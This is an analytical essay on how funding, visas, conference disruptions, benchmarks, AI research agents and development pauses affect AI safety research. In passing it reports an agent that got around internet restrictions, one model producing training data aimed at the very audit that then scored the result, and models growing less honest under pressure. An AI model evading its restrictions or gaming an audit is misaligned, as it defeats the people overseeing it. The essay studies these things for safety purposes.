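In September 2025 President Trump issued an order, initially for one year, requiring employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition for a skilled worker abroad. Earlier fees came to a few thousand dollars. OpenAI can easily afford the new fee for a researcher it wants. For a nonprofit that spends $200,000 a year on each researcher, the fees for two foreign recruits would equal the cost of employing another researcher for a year.

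Migration limits don't necessarily remove people from a field. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon (2023) compared multinational companies that depended on H-1B visas to different degrees when the visas became scarcer, and found that they hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they were refused. An AI company could place a safety researcher in London, but a ten-person nonprofit in Berkeley may have no office or supervisor abroad.

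Stricter limits can also harm the people already in the country. In the 1920s, American quotas sharply reduced immigration from eastern and southern Europe. *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (Moser and San, 2020) compared other fields with those in which scientists from these regions had worked, and estimated that the quotas reduced American invention in the affected fields by 68 per cent. But the quotas lasted for decades, scientists then couldn't work together online, and the study measured invention by patents, which are a poor measure of safety research. The study is therefore better evidence that migration limits can damage a field than of how much a one-year fee would damage it.

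Conferences face the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2018 Canada refused or delayed visas for dozens of people due to attend Black in AI events at NeurIPS in Montreal. In 2025 NeurIPS added a site in Mexico City to its main one in San Diego, partly because of visa difficulties. For 2026 it chose Sydney as the main site, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, 76 of them outside the United States. Holding the conference in several countries helps researchers who can't enter the United States, but people at one site will miss the chance to meet those at another.

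Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time an American visa application takes. He told The Transmitter that no conference was worth that (*Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*, 2026). A list of visa refusals would not include him, because he didn't apply.

### Did sanctions rules limit NeurIPS 2026?

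For four days in March 2026, researchers had good reason to think that American sanctions would keep many Chinese institutions out of NeurIPS. The conference's handbook, published on 23 March, said NeurIPS couldn't accept papers from anyone on a particular sanctions list or affiliated with someone on it. *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes this clause and puts the number of Chinese entities on the list at 873. But the handbook linked to a government search tool that covered more restrictions than the law required NeurIPS to follow.

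The broader rule would have excluded former sponsor Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) adds the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS 2026 or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. Two other Chinese societies protested the next day. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding travel to the conference and said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer recognise the conference's papers as representative work in its evaluations. CAST's boycott affected researchers whose institutions were never under sanctions.

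NeurIPS apologised the same day, blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, and corrected the link. Baptista reported for Reuters that the mistaken rule had gone further than previous restrictions. Some legal limits remained because the foundation is based in California. A later version of the NeurIPS handbook replaces the explanation with a link to State Department guidelines, which makes it harder for authors to tell whether their employer is affected.

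The mistaken rule therefore probably excluded few papers by itself, since NeurIPS withdrew it two months before reviewing began. The boycott could have had a larger effect. NeurIPS received at least 9,100 more submissions in 2026 than in 2025, and significantly more workshop proposals, but Chinese participation could have fallen even as these totals rose. If Chinese institutions supplied 40 per cent of the 2025 papers and a quarter of those authors stayed away, NeurIPS would lose about 2,200 papers, far fewer than the overall increase.

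Comparing authors' institutions in the two years would give a better answer, especially for safety papers. Most authors who stayed away could submit to ICLR or a Chinese conference instead, so few papers would disappear. Meetings between Chinese and American safety researchers are harder to replace, because these researchers have few other places to compare methods in person. NeurIPS may also have lost reviewers to the boycott when it already needed more. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore who wasn't affected by the sanctions, announced that she wouldn't review in 2026, though she welcomed the correction.

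Sanctions rules can change in researchers' favour too. In 2004 the American government reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. Roudi suggested that NeurIPS should at least say whether it had asked for an exemption.

### When a disruption helps

A shock can make room for new people and ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died early with similar fields whose leading scientist lived. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published about 20 per cent fewer papers, but other researchers published about 8 per cent more, and the newcomers' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The newcomers may have hesitated to challenge a leading scientist who was still alive.

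AI safety has fewer established leaders whose departure would open a subject to newcomers, and a funder's collapse takes money from newcomers as well as from established grantees. Still, replacement funders can make different choices. Manifund, which lets individual grantmakers act independently and publishes its grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which tries to fill urgent gaps, both started in 2023. Both might have started and grown even if FTX had survived, so an estimate shouldn't count all their grants as benefits of the collapse.

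Layoffs and resignations can also move people to places where they do more good. If Leike's research at Anthropic was better than what he could have done at OpenAI with too little computing power, that gain should be subtracted from the harm caused by the end of Superalignment. An estimate of net harm should subtract only work that the disruption made possible, not work by researchers who would have entered safety anyway.

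### Signs that appear before output falls

Publications react late. A project that stops today might have produced a preprint in six months and a conference paper in a year, so a funder who waits for the number of papers to fall will act after many people have left. These measures change sooner:

- Decision times. A rise in a funder's median wait from two months to five leaves applicants without pay even if its budget stays the same.
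- Missing reports. The Long-Term Future Fund had published no report on its grants since the first quarter of 2024 when it closed.
- Months of reserves. A group with three months of money and a renewal decision due in five is already in trouble.
- Computing power delivered, compared with what the company promised.
- Senior departures, especially when several people leave one team within months and their jobs stay vacant.
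- Job offers that people decline because of visas, and doctoral places that departments withdraw before a budget is final.
- The value of a donor's shares, if most of its giving depends on one company or industry.
- The share of invited reviewers who accept. For its 2026 workshops, NeurIPS invited 1,021 people and recruited 353, or 35 per cent. One year's figure means little, but a fall to 25 per cent the next year would leave it about 100 reviewers short if it sent the same number of invitations.

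## Whether better research conditions help safety more than capability

Most of what helps safety researchers also helps people who make AI systems more capable. The same processors can run safety or capability experiments, someone who trained on a safety fellowship can take a job building products, and capability teams can read every open safety paper. So AI research could have plenty of money, good training and reliable conferences, and still produce dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. Nobody has measured whether safety or capability research gains more from better conditions across the whole field.

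### Three views of the problem

Paul Christiano, who originated RLHF, thinks safety research depends on capable models and on basic methods that work. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, because the failures that matter will appear in those systems. On this view, a strong general AI field helps safety by giving researchers something realistic to study. He doesn't conclude that all such work is good for safety, and he wants researchers to explain which real failure a project addresses.

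Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, would support only work that improves safety more than it improves everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed the more general idea of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explore where such a policy could work. Under this approach, a method that makes models slightly safer and much more useful may be a bad use of a funder's money.

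Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, thinks even that test is too lenient. In *A note about differential technological development* he imagines that alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years, of which 900 can be split among many people working at the same time. The other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer guarantees failure, even if it also completes all 900 years of divisible work. A commenter thought the arrival date matters less than how long people have between understanding roughly how such systems will work and facing strong superintelligence. Building systems as soon as they become possible could lengthen that period.

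These views differ mainly over how much safety work has to happen in sequence and how much of it needs models that don't exist yet. Extra years without better models won't achieve much if the important experiments need those models, but they are what researchers need most if the important work is slow theory.

### Did RLHF help safety or capability?

Christiano and his colleagues developed RLHF as safety research, and companies now use it to make chatbots that people will pay for. Christiano argues that researchers couldn't study how human oversight fails until they had a system that learned from human oversight. More ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. In one of these, called debate, AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during that period and brought powerful AI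 forward by a few days.

Christiano's critics point to ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. One commenter said it brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that the convenient chat format mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The commenter later cited Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot, which seemed to have been trained in roughly that way and behaved too badly to sell. But the account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess.

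The two disagreed less about the size of the effect. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2 to 5 per cent of a year's AI investment, broadly defined, and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. RLHF is responsible for only part of that difference.

McAleese counted 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, so four weeks of their work comes to about 85 researcher-years. If interest in ChatGPT brought in even a tenth of the 700 people added since 2022, those 70 people would make up for four lost weeks in a little over a year. This wouldn't satisfy Soares, because 70 newcomers can't replace four weeks at the end of a project whose steps have to be done in sequence.

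Defenders of RLHF also say that someone else would soon have developed it. If so, both the harm and the benefit are smaller. If another company would have done the same work a year later, Christiano's group deserves credit for bringing the safety lessons forward by a year and blame for doing the same with the products. RLHF clearly had both effects, but the only estimates of their size are guesses by people who have taken a side in the argument.

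### What the Safetywashing study measured

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. To find out which safety benchmarks make this easy, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, reasoning and medical knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

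capability score of a model = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's standardised score on each benchmark and w is the benchmark's weight. The resulting capability score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means both rankings put the models in the same order, and −100 per cent means the order is reversed.

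| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
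| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so the top four safety benchmarks were hard to tell apart from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks correlate closely with capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as safety research.

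A high correlation suggests that the property will improve anyway as models get better, so safety funders can spend their money elsewhere even if the property is important. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

A measure that is sound for one purpose can also mislead when used for another. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches what turns out to be true. It is the sum of the model's calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. It is a fair way to compare two methods of correcting one model's confidence, but across different language models its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for calibration error alone.

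Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers may describe capability work as safety to win grants, and the recent growth in safety funding makes this more tempting. However, their conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive goes too far. They showed that intuition is bad at predicting which benchmark scores rise with capability, but much of the theory concerns systems far more capable than the 2024 models they tested.

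Later studies give more support to their advice to measure the correlation than to the figure of one half. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power got more facts right but tended to be less honest under pressure. The correlation between computing power and honesty was −59.9 per cent.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that how closely a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how the test is scored. They studied R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. When the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, its correlation with general knowledge was 0.71. When it counted only safe records correctly identified as safe, the correlation was 0.16, although it had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested.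 With R-Judge's usual score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models.

More capable models can also be more dangerous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of weapon design, where GPT-5 might produce harmful instructions that GPT-2 could not have written. An average correlation between capability and safety across such different risks would be hard to interpret, so a funder should ask for the correlation on the specific benchmark a grantee wants to improve.

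### When both kinds of research speed up

If better research conditions speed up safety and capability equally, the balance between them stays the same only if all safety work can go faster.

Suppose dangerous systems are 12 years away, and ordinary safety work, such as building tests and training methods, will take five years. Some slow problems come after that and need six years however many people work on them, because each step depends on the one before. At present, that leaves seven years for them, one more than they need.

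| Change | Years until dangerous systems | Years of ordinary safety work | Years left for slow problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Both 20% faster | 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Only safety 20% faster | 12 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Safety 20% faster, capability 5% faster | 11.4 | 4.2 | 7.3 |

When both speed up by 20 per cent, the slow problems miss the deadline by two months. More generally, if dangerous systems are C years away, ordinary safety work takes P years, and they speed up by factors a and b, the time left is

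C/a − P/b

With b = 1.2, the time left stays at seven years only if capability speeds up by about 7.5 per cent or less. In this example, a grant can therefore help both kinds of research without harming safety, as long as it helps safety research much more.

If researchers could start on the slow problems now, they would have 10 years after the equal speed-up, which is plenty. Starting early on work that nobody can speed up may therefore help more than speeding up the rest. But some slow problems may need a model that doesn't exist yet, in which case researchers can't start on them early.

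### AI systems as researchers

AI agents could change how fast both safety and capability research progress. The best evidence that they help safety comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which Anthropic agents mitigated ten alignment failures, including flattery, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results. Each attempt used one processor for about 30 minutes. The agents couldn't train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

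The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This stops agents from making a model safer by making it less capable, but it doesn't detect methods that also raise capability.

For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. At $4 an hour for each of five agents, that is about $130 in model fees, less than the human researchers' hourly pay of $150. However, the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. The comparison is therefore better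 evidence for the value of cheap, repeated experiments than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet created the data to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65 per cent may overstate the model's alignment.

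Agents did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra credits for processors. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

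The agents' main problem was poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of changing the research.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, but companies have since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for long.

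### Cheaper labour, scarcer checking

Agents can already do much of the work that junior researchers do, at least when a test can show whether they have succeeded. The field was already short of people who can choose a good question and recognise a bad answer, and agents make that shortage worse by producing more work to check. If ten juniors finish 20 projects a year and a senior researcher needs a week to check each one, checking takes 20 weeks. If agents finish 200 projects, checking takes about four years. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because each review took experts days.

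Checking results is probably a bigger problem for safety research than for capability research. As Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, capability researchers can usually measure what they want, such as a higher score on a coding test. Safety researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they rely on indirect tests and must judge what those tests mean. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find than people's, because training rewards agents for work that looks right to humans and because agents may make mistakes no human would.

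Copies of one model may also share blind spots, as AI reviewers do. Suppose three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. But if all three depend on one assumption, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong and causes them all to miss the flaw, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. A company that treated the tests as independent would underestimate the chance of missing the flaw by a factor of about 50.

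Computing power will become scarcer too. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days. Five agents could make 150 attempts in 15 hours if each attempt took half an hour, but they would need 90 days if each took three days. More processors would shorten the wait, but capability teams want them too. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

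In the earlier example, suppose agents double the speed of capability research but make ordinary safety work only 50 per cent faster. Dangerous systems would then arrive in six years and ordinary safety work would take 3.3 years, leaving 2.7 years for the slow problems. Even if agents cut the time needed for those problems from six years to three, there wouldn't be enough time.

Students starting a five-year doctorate now are likely to see skill at running standard experiments lose value before they graduate. Judgement about which experiments matter seems likely to keep its value longer, though AI agents may acquire that too. Programmes could let students hand routine engineering to agents and spend more time designing tests, finding mistakes and abandoning bad ideas. This is risky because people have usually learnt judgement by doing the routine work themselves. If employers stop hiring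 juniors because agents are cheaper, they may have nobody to promote when they need more supervisors.

### Slowing development to gain research time

Delaying capability is another way to help safety. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. OpenAI had announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it paused more training in September after an agent got around internet restrictions.

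If all the leading companies had stopped for those two weeks, the 1,100 people on McAleese's list would have gained about 42 researcher-years. A six-month pause would give them 550 researcher-years. Six months is long enough for two fellowships in a row but only a tenth of a doctorate. In the example where both kinds of research speed up by 20 per cent, delaying dangerous systems by two months would leave just enough time to finish the slow problems.

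A pause by one company may gain much less, because its competitors can catch up. Semafor reported that Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. An agreement between all the companies would avoid this problem but be hard to reach. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

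Christiano also objects that delay now can make progress faster and more abrupt later. If companies keep buying processors during a pause, their next training run can be larger, and researchers may have less time to study the models in between. If the companies partly catch up afterwards, a six-month pause might delay dangerous systems by only three months. Limits on the size of training runs would reduce this effect if they stayed in place after the pause.

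Pauses can also interrupt safety research. The Press Trust of India quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause covered evaluation and tool use, as well as training, for its most capable models. That may have been necessary to prevent another break-in, but it would also have delayed research on how those models behave as agents. When it is safe, companies can give safety researchers more useful time by stopping the training of larger models while keeping existing ones available in a secure setting.
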